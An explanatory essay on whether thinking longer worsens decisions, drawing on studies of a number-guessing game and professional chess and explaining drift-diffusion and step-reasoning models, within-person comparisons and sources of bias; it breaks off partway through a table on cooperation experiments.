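# Does Thinking Longer Make Decisions Worse? Evidence from Repeated Games and Chess

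## What would it mean to think too long about a decision?

Economists and psychologists who study decisions often record how long a person took to make a choice and how good the choice was. Most people expect slower choices to be better. They tell each other to sleep on a big decision, and legislators have written a similar idea into law. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* (Spiliopoulos and Ortmann, 2017), a survey of research on decision times, mentions cooling-off periods, which let consumers back out of a purchase that a seller hurried them into.

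Two studies go against that expectation. Gill and Prowse (2022), in *Strategic Complexity and the Value of Thinking*, had students play a number-guessing game for ten rounds, and found that students were less likely to win when they thought for longer than they usually did. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, found that professional chess players are less likely to play the best move when they take longer over it. The students competed for six dollars a round and the professionals played in tournaments with substantial prize funds, so the settings have little in common. Both results look like overthinking, but people use that word for at least three different claims, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

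### Three meanings of overthinking

Suppose someone spends three evenings comparing washing machines and chooses one slightly better than the model she liked on the first evening. She made a better choice, but she still thought too long if the extra evenings were worth more to her than the improvement. Overthinking in this sense means continuing to think after the likely improvement no longer justifies the time. Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, applies this idea to online chess. A player spends too long on a move when a little more time would be worth more on future moves than on the current one. To show that someone overthinks in this way, a researcher has to measure the improvement in the decision and the value of the lost time on the same scale.

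A student in a multiple-choice test might mark the right answer, keep staring at the question, begin to suspect a trick and switch to a wrong one. The extra thought made the choice itself worse, and would have done so even in a test with no time limit. Showing this requires comparing her final answer with the one she would have given had she stopped earlier, which nobody can fully observe. Rohrer and Murayama (2023) explain in *These are not the effects you are looking for* that this problem is general, because a causal effect on one person is the difference between two possible outcomes, only one of which ever happens.

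Researchers can approximate the missing outcome by asking people for provisional choices as they think. They can also randomly assign many people to shorter or longer thinking times and compare the averages, which gives the average effect but not the effect on each person. In games, a time limit may change more than the amount of thinking because, as Spiliopoulos and Ortmann point out, a player who knows that her opponent is also short of time may change her guess about what the opponent will do.

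The remaining claim, that someone took longer than usual to decide, is much weaker. A customer who normally orders lunch in a minute might take five minutes today because the restaurant has a new menu. We can establish this with a stopwatch and a record of her past ordering times, but we can't tell from it whether the extra four minutes were wasted or led her to a worse lunch.

Each of these claims can become true at a different point in the same decision. Suppose the washing-machine buyer values an hour of her time at $5 and usually spends one hour on such a purchase. After one hour she would pick a machine worth $300 to her, after two hours one worth $310, after three hours one worth $312, and after four hours, because she has become confused, one worth $309. The second hour exceeds her usual time but is worth spending, because it gains $10 and costs $5. The third hour still improves her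 choice, but it gains only $2 and costs $5. Her choice gets worse only in the fourth hour.

Let V(t) be the expected value of the choice she would make after thinking for a time t, and C(t) the value she gives up by spending that time. Further thought isn't worth the time where V′(t) < C′(t), and it makes the choice worse where V′(t) < 0. If C always increases with t, thought that makes the choice worse is never worth the time, but a lot of thought that isn't worth the time leaves the choice no worse. "Longer than usual" describes only t, not V or C.

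In *Time Trouble Misery*, a former competitive chess player recalls spending twenty minutes on moves that turned out no better than the ones two minutes would have produced, which left less time for the rest of the game. Sometimes the long think led to a worse move because the player began to see threats that were not there. This is a believable description of what overthinking feels like, but it is weak evidence, since the player never got to compare the two-minute move with the twenty-minute move.

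Published accounts do not always keep these meanings separate. In an early version of *Using Response Times to Measure Strategic Complexity and the Value of Thinking*, Gill and Prowse (2017) wrote that "overthinking" is detrimental to performance, but they had measured players thinking for longer than they normally would. The word is gone from the abstract of the 2022 version, where they also warn that their result does not imply that forcing people to think for less time would improve their play. A Neuroscience News article on the chess research said that slow players "are overthinking because their initial intuition failed them". Many readers will take that to mean that the players should have moved sooner, which is a claim about V(t) and needs different evidence.

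### Time, quality and difficulty

Suppose a chess player starts a game with two hours on her clock. By her twenty-fifth move she has thirty minutes left, and she thinks for twelve of them before she moves. Her *decision time*, the time she takes to make this one choice, is twelve minutes. (Economists and psychologists usually call it response time.) Her *time budget*, the time she has left for this and later decisions, falls from thirty minutes to eighteen while she thinks. *Time pressure* is the constraint that a small time budget puts on a decision.

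Thinking longer about one decision doesn't always leave less time for later ones. In the guessing game, every player had ninety seconds in each round, and all groups moved on together when the time ended. Answering early saved no time for later rounds, so the main drawback of thinking longer was the effort. In chess, time used on one move is no longer available for the rest of the game.

*Decision quality* is how good a choice was by an outside standard. In the guessing game, the natural standard is whether the player won the round. In chess, it is usually whether she played the move recommended by a chess engine, a program that searches through possible continuations and plays far better than any human. These are different kinds of standard. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann distinguish accuracy, which concerns the choice, from performance, which concerns what the choice earns. A player who picks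 the second-best move has made an error in accuracy. But if the move is almost as good as the best one and she found it in ten seconds, it may have been sensible to risk the error, because she can use the minutes she saved on a position where a mistake would lose the game. So a fall in accuracy is weak evidence that someone managed her time badly.

Difficulty also needs two terms. *Measured difficulty* is difficulty according to an outside measure, such as the number of positions an engine must search to look a set number of moves ahead. *Perceived difficulty* is how hard the decision is for this person at this moment. Suppose two players reach the same position, which one of them studied last week and the other has never seen anything like. The engine's count is the same for both, but the decision is much harder for the second player. Outside measures only partly capture perceived difficulty,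 so a researcher who compares decisions of equal measured difficulty may still be comparing easy decisions with hard ones.

### Choosing against other people

Both the guessing game and chess involve strategic choice, meaning that how well a player does depends on what others choose, so she has to consider how they think. The guessing game is a *p-beauty contest*, in which each player picks a number and whoever is closest to a fraction p of the average wins. In Gill and Prowse's version, three players each pick a whole number from 0 to 100, and p is 0.7.

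A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only her own choice. In this game the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero. If all three players choose the same higher number, the target is below it, and any one of them can win the whole prize by choosing a slightly lower number. If all three choose zero, nobody can go lower, and a player who switches to a higher number alone loses.

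Zero is still a poor choice in some rounds. Suppose the other two players pick 50 and 40. If the third picks zero, the average is 30 and the target is 21. The player who picked 40 is 19 away and wins, while zero is 21 away. The third player would have won with any number from 4 to 39. A player can therefore reason correctly to the equilibrium and lose to people who did not, so distance from equilibrium and failure to win are different measures of a bad choice.

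*Level-k reasoning* is a model of players who reason only part of the way. A level-0 player follows some unstrategic rule, such as picking at random. A level-1 player chooses as if everyone else were level 0, a level-2 player as if everyone else were level 1, and so on. If level-0 choices average 50, a level-1 player aims for 0.7 × 50 = 35, a level-2 player for about 25 and a level-3 player for about 17 (ignoring the small effect of her own number on the average). A level-3 player has to work out the choices at the levels below her to find her own, so Spiliopoulos and Ortmann infer that decision time should rise with the level. On this model slow players ought to be more sophisticated, which makes it more surprising that a player does badly in her slow rounds.

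### Who decides when to stop

In the guessing game and in chess, players choose how long to think, within a limit. Economists call such decision times endogenous, and they call them exogenous when an experimenter imposes a deadline or a minimum wait. The distinction matters because the time a player chooses to spend depends partly on how the decision is going.

Someone doing a crossword fills in some answers within seconds and thinks about others for three minutes before guessing. Her slow answers will contain more mistakes than her quick ones, but this doesn't show that thinking longer causes mistakes, because the hard clues caused both the delay and the errors. The three minutes may well have made her guesses better than they would have been after ten seconds.

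She may also have had the right word early on a few clues and argued herself out of it. Her finished grid, with a time next to each answer, looks the same either way. An experimenter can break the link between hard clues and long times by setting the thinking time at random. Someone who only watches people choose their own times has to account for that link in another way, usually by choosing carefully which decisions to compare.

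### Comparing people and comparing decisions

A *between-person comparison* compares people who are slow on average with people who are fast on average. A *within-person comparison* compares one person's slower decisions with the same person's faster ones. The two can lead to different conclusions, as the invented quiz results below show. Each contestant gave as many quick answers as slow ones.

| Contestant | Quick answers | Slow answers | Overall average |
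|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 seconds, 90% right | 50 seconds, 70% right | 40 seconds, 80% right |
| Ben | 5 seconds, 60% right | 25 seconds, 40% right | 15 seconds, 50% right |

Ana is slower than Ben and gets far more questions right. But each of them is 20 percentage points less accurate on their own slow answers than on their fast ones. A line fitted to both contestants' answers together would show accuracy rising by about 3 percentage points for every ten extra seconds, which isn't true of either contestant.

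Reversals like this also occur in real data. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives the trade-off between speed and accuracy as a well-established example. Faster people are generally also more accurate, probably because general mental ability helps with both, but a given person usually makes more errors when going faster. Both patterns are the opposite of those in the Ana and Ben example.

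*Fixed effects* are a regression method for isolating the within-person part. In the simplest case, the method subtracts each person's own averages before comparing answers. Ana's quick answers become 10 seconds faster and 10 points better than her average, and her slow ones 10 seconds slower and 10 points worse. Ben's figures are the same. The subtraction removes the difference in level between the two contestants and leaves a loss of one point for each extra second.

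The method is useful because it removes the effect of everything constant about a person, including things nobody measured, such as Ana's general knowledge, her patience, and how seriously she takes quizzes. Researchers can also make comparisons within a narrower unit than the person. Gill and Prowse compare a player with herself in rounds where she faces the same kind of situation. Sunde and colleagues compare a chess player's moves only with her other moves in the same game, which also holds the opponent constant.

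Fixed effects do not remove the influence of anything that changes from one decision to the next. Rohrer and Murayama give the example of people who are happier on days when they talk more. Talking may have cheered them up, or a party may have made them both more talkative and happier. Comparing each person only with herself does not solve this problem, because the party happened on only some of her days. Question difficulty poses the same problem in the quiz, because Ana may have spent 50 seconds on exactly the questions she found hard.

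Even within one person, slower answers can be better or worse than faster ones, depending on why her times vary. In the trade-off that Kievit and colleagues describe, she puts more weight on speed at some moments and on care at others, and her faster answers are worse. If she instead answers a mixture of easy and hard questions and chooses how long to spend on each, her faster answers may well be her best.

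## Why can slower decisions be worse even when thinking helps?

Ana's slow quiz answers could be her worst ones even if every extra second helped her, because she may be slowest on the hardest questions. The *drift-diffusion model* expresses this idea mathematically. In the model, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary and triggers a choice. Psychologists first used it for perception tasks, in which people identify something they see or hear. Economists have since applied it to purchases and games.

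### How evidence builds up to a choice

Suppose someone has to decide which of two phone contracts will cost her less. One of them really is cheaper, but she can't tell which at a glance. She thinks about roaming charges, which seem to favour one contract, then about the price after the first year, which seems to favour the other, and so on. The model reduces all this to a running total of evidence, Z. Let Z go up when a consideration favours the contract that is in fact cheaper, and down when it favours the other. After she has thought for a time t, the total is

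Z(t) = δt + αB(t).

The *drift*, δ, is the average speed at which evidence moves towards the right answer. It is high for a decision she finds easy and close to zero for one she finds hard, so it corresponds to perceived difficulty, not to anything an engine could count. B(t) is Brownian motion, a random path that starts at zero and wanders without a trend, and α sets the size of this noise. After a time t, the drift has contributed δt, while the noise is typically about α√t away from zero. Thinking helps in the model because if she thinks four times as long, the drift's contribution grows fourfold and the noise only doubles.

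She stops when Z reaches either +b or −b. At +b she picks the cheaper contract, and at −b she picks the dearer one. The two boundaries are equally far from zero because she doesn't know which direction is the right one. A high b means that she wants a lot of evidence before she commits herself. Two formulas then give her chance of being right and the average time she takes:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2δb/α²))

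mean decision time = (b/δ) · tanh(δb/α²)

The function tanh is roughly equal to its argument when the argument is small, and levels off at 1 when it is large. The second formula follows from the first. Noise averages out to zero, so the average evidence when she stops is δ times the mean decision time. She stops at +b with probability P and at −b with probability 1 − P, so the average evidence is also b(2P − 1). Setting the two equal gives a mean time of b(2P − 1)/δ, where 2P − 1 equals tanh(δb/α²).

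In this example, α = 1, the easy problem has a drift of 1, and the hard problem has a drift of 0.2. The time units are arbitrary.

| | Right at b = 1 | Mean time at b = 1 | Right at b = 2 | Mean time at b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem (δ = 1) | 88% | 0.76 | 98% | 1.93 |
| Hard problem (δ = 0.2) | 60% | 0.99 | 69% | 3.80 |

With the boundary at 1, she takes about 30 percent longer on the hard problem than the easy one and gets it right far less often. Someone who recorded only her times and results would find that her slower decisions were worse. But if she raises the boundary to 2, she thinks longer about both problems and does better on both, so following advice to decide faster would make her worse at both.

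The same pattern appears if we sort her answers by the time she took. Suppose half her problems are easy and half hard, and she keeps the boundary at 1. Of the answers she gives at time 0.5, 46 percent are to hard problems, and 75 percent of all the answers are right. By time 3 she has finished most of the easy problems, so of the answers she gives then, 74 percent are to hard problems, and only 67 percent of all the answers are right. Her later answers are less accurate because more of the remaining problems are hard, not because her judgement on any of them got worse with time.

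A more patient person faces the same mixture with a boundary of 2. He takes 2.86 units on average and gets 84 percent right, while she takes 0.87 units and gets 74 percent right. As with Ana and Ben, slower people do better, but each person's slower decisions are worse. The model produces this pattern using only differences in patience and difficulty.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Difficulty explains the pattern so far, but slower decisions can also be less accurate when difficulty doesn't vary. Suppose the woman with the phone contracts could face the same decision a thousand times, with fresh noise each time. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, proved that whether her slower attempts are more accurate than her quick ones depends only on the slope of the boundary. They are more accurate if the boundary rises as she thinks,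 less accurate if it falls, and equally accurate if it is constant.

The reason is visible in the odds. Suppose she stops at time t, when the boundary stands at b(t). To have reached the right boundary, the noise must have supplied b(t) − δt, and to have reached the wrong one it must have supplied −b(t) − δt. Comparing the probabilities of those two amounts of noise gives the odds that she is right:

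P(correct) / P(wrong) = exp(2δb(t)/α²).

The chance that her answer is right depends on time only through the height of the boundary. (She must also not have crossed a boundary earlier, but by symmetry this changes both probabilities in the same proportion.) With the boundary fixed at 1, her answers to the easy problem are 88 percent right whether she gives them at time 0.3 or at time 3. If the boundary starts at 2 and falls to 1 as she thinks, her accuracy falls from close to 98 percent for early answers to close to 88 percent for late ones.

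Under a constant boundary, a person who gathers evidence for ten times as long is no more accurate. People stop early when they happen to receive strong signals, so someone who is still deciding has evidence that has been indecisive so far. Fudenberg and colleagues call this a *selection effect*, and it exactly offsets the benefit of the extra information.

When difficulty varies, there is a second selection effect, because quick decisions tend to be about easy problems. Fudenberg and colleagues worked out the result for drifts that are normally distributed around zero, where the sign of the drift now shows which option is right. With a constant boundary, accuracy always falls with time. To keep accuracy level, the decision maker would have to raise the boundary over time. If α and the standard deviation of the drifts are both 1, the boundary has to grow in proportion to √(1 + t), so it must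 double by time 3.

### Should the boundary fall?

Whether a sensible person may want to lower her boundary depends on what she knows about the stakes. Suppose the woman knows that one contract is exactly $100 cheaper, but not which, and after an hour her evidence is back at zero. Since she is sure that the $100 difference exists, she can only conclude that the noise has cancelled out the signal. She is back where she started, with the same amount to gain, so she should use the same boundary. A constant boundary is the best policy in this case, which Fudenberg and colleagues take from older work on statistical testing.

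Suppose instead that she has no idea how much the contracts differ in price. After an hour of balanced evidence, she can infer that they probably cost about the same. She then has little to gain from finding out which is cheaper, so she should just choose one. Fudenberg and colleagues model her initial uncertainty about the value of each option with a normal distribution and assume that each unit of time she spends thinking reduces her payoff by the same amount. They prove that she should stop once her estimate of the difference between the options exceeds a threshold, and that this threshold falls steadily towards zero as she thinks.

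The boundary on the evidence itself also shrinks to zero, eventually in proportion to 1/t, but it can rise for a while along the way because the same amount of evidence moves her beliefs less when she has already collected a lot. So the theory doesn't guarantee that slower attempts at one fixed problem are worse. But if her initial beliefs about the options are correct on average, it does guarantee that her accuracy across a long series of different decisions never rises with decision time.

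That guarantee applies only within one kind of decision. People expect two houses to differ in value by more than two lunches do, so they should spend longer choosing between houses than between lunches, even when the actual difference is the same. Someone who mixed housing decisions with lunch orders could find almost any relationship between time and accuracy.

The theory's prediction also depends on the cost of time being constant. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), the first version of the same paper, includes a proof that any boundary could be the best if the cost of time can change freely as a person thinks. This makes the theory harder to test in chess, where each minute becomes more valuable as the clock runs down. In laboratory choices, where the cost is more plausibly constant, Fudenberg and colleagues found that an approximation to their falling boundary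 described more subjects than a constant boundary did.

### What do standard models predict?

In the most standard drift-diffusion model, with a constant boundary and a fixed drift, accuracy doesn't change with decision time. Sunde and colleagues, however, write that standard drift-diffusion models predict better choices from longer decision times when difficulty is held constant, and that the negative association they found in chess contradicts this.

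In the standard model, thinking longer improves choices if someone else sets the time. Suppose an experimenter makes people think for exactly one unit, ignoring any boundary, and then choose the option that the evidence favours. With α = 1, they are right 84 percent of the time on the easy problem and 58 percent on the hard one. After four units, these figures rise to 98 and 66 percent. Longer times also go with better choices if people raise their boundaries for some decisions, perhaps because a mistake would be serious. But chess players choose their own times. If their boundary never moves and every position is equally hard for them, their slow moves should be exactly as good as their fast ones.

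If difficulty is fixed, the constant-boundary model predicts that accuracy stays level as decisions take longer. Sunde and colleagues found that accuracy falls, which would count against the model if they had held difficulty fixed. But they conclude that perceived difficulty still varies after they control for measured difficulty. When perceived difficulty varies, a constant boundary also produces falling accuracy, so the chess data give us no reason to prefer a falling boundary to a constant one.

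Sunde and colleagues favour the version in which players are uncertain about how much the moves differ in value. This describes a chess position sensibly, and it also has theoretical support from Fudenberg and colleagues, who derive their falling boundary from optimal learning, while many older models assume that drifts vary from trial to trial. But it isn't the only version that fits. An earlier version of the chess study, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), states that selection arises only when people are uncertain about the values of their options. This is too strong. Selection also arises when the gap between the options is known and the boundary is constant, because strong early signals lead to quick and accurate decisions. Easy problems have the same effect whenever difficulty varies.

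Telling a constant boundary from a falling one would require many decisions by one person at the same perceived difficulty, which tournament chess can hardly provide. Chess players also choose among dozens of moves, while the model has only two options. The 2022 version applies the model to pairs of moves, which is a reasonable approximation, but the formulas above are unlikely to give a grandmaster's error rate.

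### Thinking in steps

Continuous accumulation of evidence may poorly describe how someone works out what a level-2 player would do in the guessing game. She reasons in distinct steps, and half a step may be of no use to her. Alaoui and Penta (2016), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, proposed a model of this kind of thinking in which players act as if they weigh costs against benefits. As Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2021) summarise it in *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*, a player takes another step of reasoning if its value to her exceeds its cognitive cost. They also assume that her decision time is the sum of the times she spends on the steps.

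Slower decisions can also be worse in this model. Suppose successive steps of thinking are worth $20, $10, $5, $2.50, $1.25 and $0.63 to a player, and each minute of thought costs her $1. On an easy problem, each step takes one minute. She stops after five steps and five minutes because the sixth step would cost more than it is worth. On a hard problem, each step takes three minutes and so costs $3, and she stops after three steps. She has then thought for nine minutes, almost twice as long as on the easy problem, but has understood less.

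This depends on numbers that could have been otherwise. If she takes n steps of s minutes each, her decision time is n × s. When a harder problem lengthens the steps to s′ and cuts their number to n′, her total time rises only if

s′/s > n/n′.

The hard problem takes longer only if the time per step grows by a larger factor than the number of steps falls. In the example, each step takes three times as long and the number of steps falls by a factor of 5/3, so she spends longer on the hard problem. Suppose instead that the first step is worth $20 and the next four are worth $2 each. She still takes five steps in five minutes on the easy problem, but she stops after one three-minute step on the hard one, so her worse decision is also her faster one.

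The extra cost must also be extra time. A step might become more unpleasant without taking longer, for instance because she is tired. If each step still takes a minute but costs her $3 in effort, she goes back to three steps in the original example and finishes in three minutes. Sunde and colleagues point out that, in general, the model has no sharp implications for decision time until someone specifies how steps translate into minutes.

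People take longer to choose between options that are close in value. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier expect the same of steps of reasoning, so that a step takes longer when less depends on it. A player with a small prize at stake would then take fewer steps and spend longer on each. She could end up slower and less sophisticated than a player with a large prize, even though the game is equally complicated for both.

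### Giving up on the hardest problems

If each step of the hard problem took 25 minutes instead of three, even the first step would cost more than the $20 it is worth, so the player would guess at once. Her decision time can therefore rise at first as problems become harder, then fall sharply. Gonçalves (2024), in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, proved that this also happens in a version of the drift-diffusion model.

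In Gonçalves's model, the decision-maker knows in advance how hard a problem is, but not its answer, and chooses her boundary accordingly. Each unit of time she spends reduces her payoff by the same amount. Gonçalves measures complexity by the ratio of drift to noise (δ/α in the notation used here), where a lower ratio means a more complex problem. As complexity increases, accuracy falls steadily, while expected decision time rises to a single peak and then falls.

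To see the size of the effect, suppose that a right answer is worth $100, a wrong one nothing, and a unit of time costs $5. Let c be the cost of a unit of time as a fraction of the prize, so that c = 0.05. For two options that are equally likely to be right, Gonçalves's solution simplifies to one equation. She should stop when the log-odds of being right, ℓ, satisfy

ℓ + sinh(ℓ) = (δ/α)²/c,

where sinh(ℓ) is (exp(ℓ) − exp(−ℓ))/2. The left side grows with ℓ, so she should demand more certainty on easier problems. The table compares her with someone who uses a boundary of 1 for everything, again with α = 1.

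| Drift | Right, boundary fixed at 1 | Mean time, boundary fixed at 1 | Right, boundary adjusted | Mean time, boundary adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 99% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 97% | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 87% | 2.72 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 | 60% | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 | 52% | 0.25 |

The person with the fixed boundary takes longer on each harder problem in the table, so we could use her times to rank the five problems by difficulty. The person who adjusts her boundary takes longest on the middle problem. She spends less time on the hardest problem than on the easiest, because she makes progress on it so slowly that she would rather guess. Her slower decisions would therefore be worse if we looked only at her three easiest problems, but better if we looked only at her three hardest.

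Making a problem easier has two opposing effects on decision time. Each minute of thought brings more information, which lengthens decisions by making it worth aiming for greater certainty. But a person also reaches any given level of certainty sooner, which shortens them. The first effect is stronger among very hard problems and the second among easy ones. Gonçalves shows that decision time does not rise steadily with complexity under a much wider range of assumptions about the cost of information, as long as time increases with the total cost of the information a person acquires. Information is free at one extreme of complexity and not worth acquiring at the other, so the total cost must peak somewhere in between, possibly more than once.

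How decision time changes with complexity depends on whether people recognise how hard the problem is. In a later version of *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, Gonçalves (2026) shows that decision time rises with complexity when people don't adjust their stopping rule to it. When they see the complexity beforehand and adjust as well as they can, decision time rises and then falls, forming a hump. Real people are probably somewhere between the two. A chess player can often see that a position is messy before she starts to calculate, but sometimes she discovers it ten minutes in. Sunde and colleagues saw no sign of a hump in their chess data, but they note that they could hardly test for one because they can't observe perceived difficulty.

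Where people do adjust, time is a poor measure of both difficulty and ability. In an extension of the model, Gonçalves lets people choose how hard to concentrate and assumes that concentrating is easier for able people. Able people are then always more accurate, but they are faster than others on simple problems and slower on very complex ones, where the others have given up. Similarly, an exam script handed in half an hour early may be one of the best or one of the worst.

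Gonçalves suggests another way to measure complexity, which is to pay people one extra cent for choosing a particular option and see how many switch to it. A cent hardly matters to people who are confident about which option is better, so more people switch when the problem is complex and many of them are nearly undecided. The researcher doesn't need to know which option is right for anyone, so the method is useful for choices like insurance plans, where the best option depends on private circumstances.

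### What if she had to stop earlier?

All these models can produce data in which slow decisions are worse, but as described above, none implies that interrupting slow decisions would improve them.

Suppose the boundary is constant at 1, and we interrupt the woman with the phone contracts when her evidence is halfway to one of the boundaries and make her pick the contract she currently leans towards. On the easy problem, she is right 73 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent if we had left her alone. On the hard problem, the interruption reduces her accuracy from 60 to 55 percent. These figures are the same however long she has already been thinking, because only her evidence affects her odds of being right.

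Interrupting her might still leave her better off if her boundary was too high to begin with. At the prices used above, a boundary of 2 on the hard problem gives her a 69 percent chance of $100 and takes $19 worth of time, so she nets $50 on average, the same as if she had tossed a coin at the start. With a boundary of 1 she is right less often but nets about $55. She was overthinking in the sense that the extra thought improved her choice by too little to justify the time. On the easy problem a boundary of 2 is worth the time, and making her hurry would leave her about $4 worse off.

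A forced stop also leaves a player with less information when she is unsure how far apart the options are and lowers her boundary as Fudenberg and colleagues recommend. But this probably does little harm if she has been thinking for a long time, because decisions that last that long tend to be between options of similar value. A player who makes many mistakes in her slowest decisions may therefore lose very little from them.

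In the step model, interrupting a player early prevents her from taking steps she considered worthwhile. If we interrupt her after five minutes on the hard problem, where each step takes three minutes, she has finished one step and lost the next two, which were worth $15 to her. The two minutes she spent on the unfinished step may have gained her nothing. In *Cost-benefit analysis in reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2018) list choking under pressure and an aversion to thinking or overthinking among the patterns for which their cost-benefit approach does not seem to hold.

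If someone adjusts her thinking time to a problem's complexity, as in Gonçalves's model, a deadline would mostly interrupt her on moderately difficult problems. She answers simple problems and gives up on hopeless ones before the deadline arrives. Any deadline that interrupts her makes her worse off, because she was already choosing the best time to stop.

In a model, stopping early can improve the choice itself only if some thinking leads the wrong way. The simplest way to add such thinking is to make the drift negative. The woman might have misread a clause about roaming charges, so the more expensive contract appeals to her more as she works through the details. With a drift of −0.2, she is right 40 percent of the time at a boundary of 1 and 31 percent at a boundary of 2. If only some of her problems are like this, her slow decisions will still be worse on average than her quick ones,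 just as they were when every minute of thought helped.

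## How do difficulty and time budgets mislead comparisons of fast and slow decisions?

If we know how difficulty and time budgets vary with decision time, we can work out the size and direction of the bias in a comparison of fast and slow decisions.

### How large is the difficulty bias?

A student is taking an exam in which the examiner marks each answer out of 100. Each extra minute she spends on a problem adds 2 points to her score, and each unit of difficulty costs her 10. She gives harder problems more time, so each extra minute goes with another half unit of difficulty. If T is the number of minutes and H the difficulty, her expected score is

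score = 70 + 2T − 10H.

| Problem | Difficulty | Minutes spent | Score | Score if she had stopped two minutes earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 6 | 82 | 78 |
| Medium | 1 | 8 | 76 | 72 |
| Hard | 2 | 10 | 70 | 66 |

Her slower answers are worse by 3 points a minute, yet stopping two minutes earlier would have cost her 4 points on every problem. A researcher who records her times and scores, but not the difficulty, will estimate the effect of a minute at −3 points. The general formula is

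estimated effect of a minute = true effect + (effect of hidden difficulty on quality) × (difficulty that goes with each extra minute),

or β̂ = β + γλ in symbols. Here −3 = 2 + (−10 × 0.5). When the researcher compares two answers that took a minute more and a minute less, the slower one had the benefit of another minute's thought, worth β. But it was also an answer to a problem that was on average λ units harder, and each of those units changes the score by γ. Statisticians call the product γλ *omitted-variable bias*. The difficulty is hidden only from the researcher. The student may be well aware of it.

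The true effect is positive in this example, but the estimate is negative whenever an extra minute goes with more than 0.2 units of difficulty. The researcher can't recover the true effect from the estimate alone, because she would also get −3 if the minutes were useless and each went with 0.3 units of difficulty, or if difficulty never varied and each minute of thought lowered the student's score by 3 points. Collecting another million answers would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't help her distinguish between these cases.

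The bias can also be positive. If the student gives up quickly on hard problems, as people do with the hardest problems in Gonçalves's model, she spends longer on the easier ones. With λ at −0.5, the estimate is 2 + 5 = 7 points a minute, which greatly overstates the benefit of thinking.

### What a time budget does

The student also has a time budget for the whole exam, which limits how long she can think about any one problem. A small budget may also make her use that time less well, because she panics or stops checking her answers. Her remaining budget depends partly on her earlier decisions, since being slow at the start leaves her less time later.

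To see the combined effect of the limit and the stress, suppose a researcher pools answers from students who have plenty of time left and students who have almost none. A student who has almost no time left loses 20 points because of stress, in addition to what she loses by thinking for less time. Everything else is as before.

| Time budget | Problem | Minutes spent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full clock | Easy | 6 | 82 |
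| Full clock | Medium | 8 | 76 |
| Nearly empty clock | Easy | 1 | 52 |
| Nearly empty clock | Medium | 3 | 46 |

Among students with the same budget, slower answers are still worse by 3 points a minute. But a line fitted to all four rows rises by almost 5 points a minute, because long answers come mostly from students with full clocks, who would have done better anyway. The formula still works with a product added for each hidden variable. In the pooled data, difficulty lowers the estimate by 0.69 and stress raises it by 3.45, which gives 2 − 0.69 + 3.45 = 4.76.

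Comparing only students with the same budget removes the bias from stress, but it returns the estimate to −3, which is further from the true value of 2 than the pooled estimate was. The two biases had partly cancelled out, so correcting for only one can give a worse answer than correcting for neither.

A different problem arises because time spent on earlier decisions leaves less for later ones. Suppose the student spends 13 minutes on an early problem of medium difficulty instead of her usual 8, and scores 86 instead of 76. This leaves her three minutes for a later medium problem, on which she scores 46 instead of 76. She overthought the early problem, in the sense that the extra time gained her 10 points there and lost her 30 later. But a comparison of individual answers would count this as evidence in favour of thinking longer, because her slow answer scored high and her quick one scored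 low.

The student may also be short of time because she has found the exam hard so far. If the remaining problems are on similar topics, she will probably find those hard too, and a researcher might blame stress for mistakes caused by the difficulty of the problems.

### Comparing people who spent the same time

Comparing people who spent equally long on a decision but had different time budgets does not fully separate the effect of stress from the effect of how long they thought. When two people each stop after six minutes, one may have chosen to stop with plenty of time left while the other ran out of time.

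This time, suppose stress has no effect. Students with full clocks again spend 6, 8 and 10 minutes on the easy, medium and hard problems, and average 76 points. Other students have only 6 minutes for whichever problem they face, and they use all of it. They score 82, 72 and 62, an average of 72. The extra thinking allowed by the larger budget therefore raises the average by 4 points.

If the researcher looks only at answers that took six minutes, the students with full clocks average 82, because they spent six minutes only on easy problems. The others still average 72. The gap has grown to 10 points and looks like the effect of stress, because everyone spent the same time. Decision time is what methodologists call a *collider*. It depends on both the budget and the difficulty of the problem, so comparing only decisions that took the same time creates a link between budget and difficulty that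 did not exist before.

Sunde and colleagues found that professional chess players choose better moves when they have more time left, but only when decision time is held constant. They suggest that a larger budget may reduce stress or cognitive load. That is plausible, but selection may explain some of the result. If a player moves after thinking for two minutes, she probably likes her move if she has an hour left, but with ten seconds left she may have moved only because she was running out of time.

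Leaving decision time out of the comparison avoids this problem and gives the total effect of the time budget, including the extra thinking it allows. But this works only if people with large and small budgets face equally hard decisions. That is doubtful in chess, where a player may be short of time because the game has been difficult.

### Are people generous by instinct?

The best-known dispute about decision times concerns cooperation. *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reported ten studies in which people played games for money. In a typical game, four strangers each received 40 units of money and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally, so each unit contributed returned half a unit to every player, including the one who gave it. Each player therefore earned most by giving nothing, even though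 the group earned most if everyone gave everything.

Rand and colleagues found that people who decided faster gave more, and concluded that cooperation is intuitive and that reflection can make people more selfish. Their evidence also included experiments in which they made people decide quickly or slowly, but much of the later argument was about the decision times people chose for themselves.

Interpretations of fast and slow decisions draw on dual-process theories. *Rethinking fast and slow* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016) describes these as theories that distinguish processes a stimulus triggers automatically from deliberate ones that use working memory and can override the automatic response. Even if automatic processes are faster, a fast choice may not be automatic, because people also choose quickly when they have thought about the options and clearly prefer one.

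Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, tested this by changing how attractive it was to give. They had 175 people in Zurich play the game three times, each time with a different return per unit contributed. Participants learned what the others had done only at the end.

| Return to each member per unit given | Average share given | Share given by the faster half | Share given by the slower half |
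|---|---|---|---|
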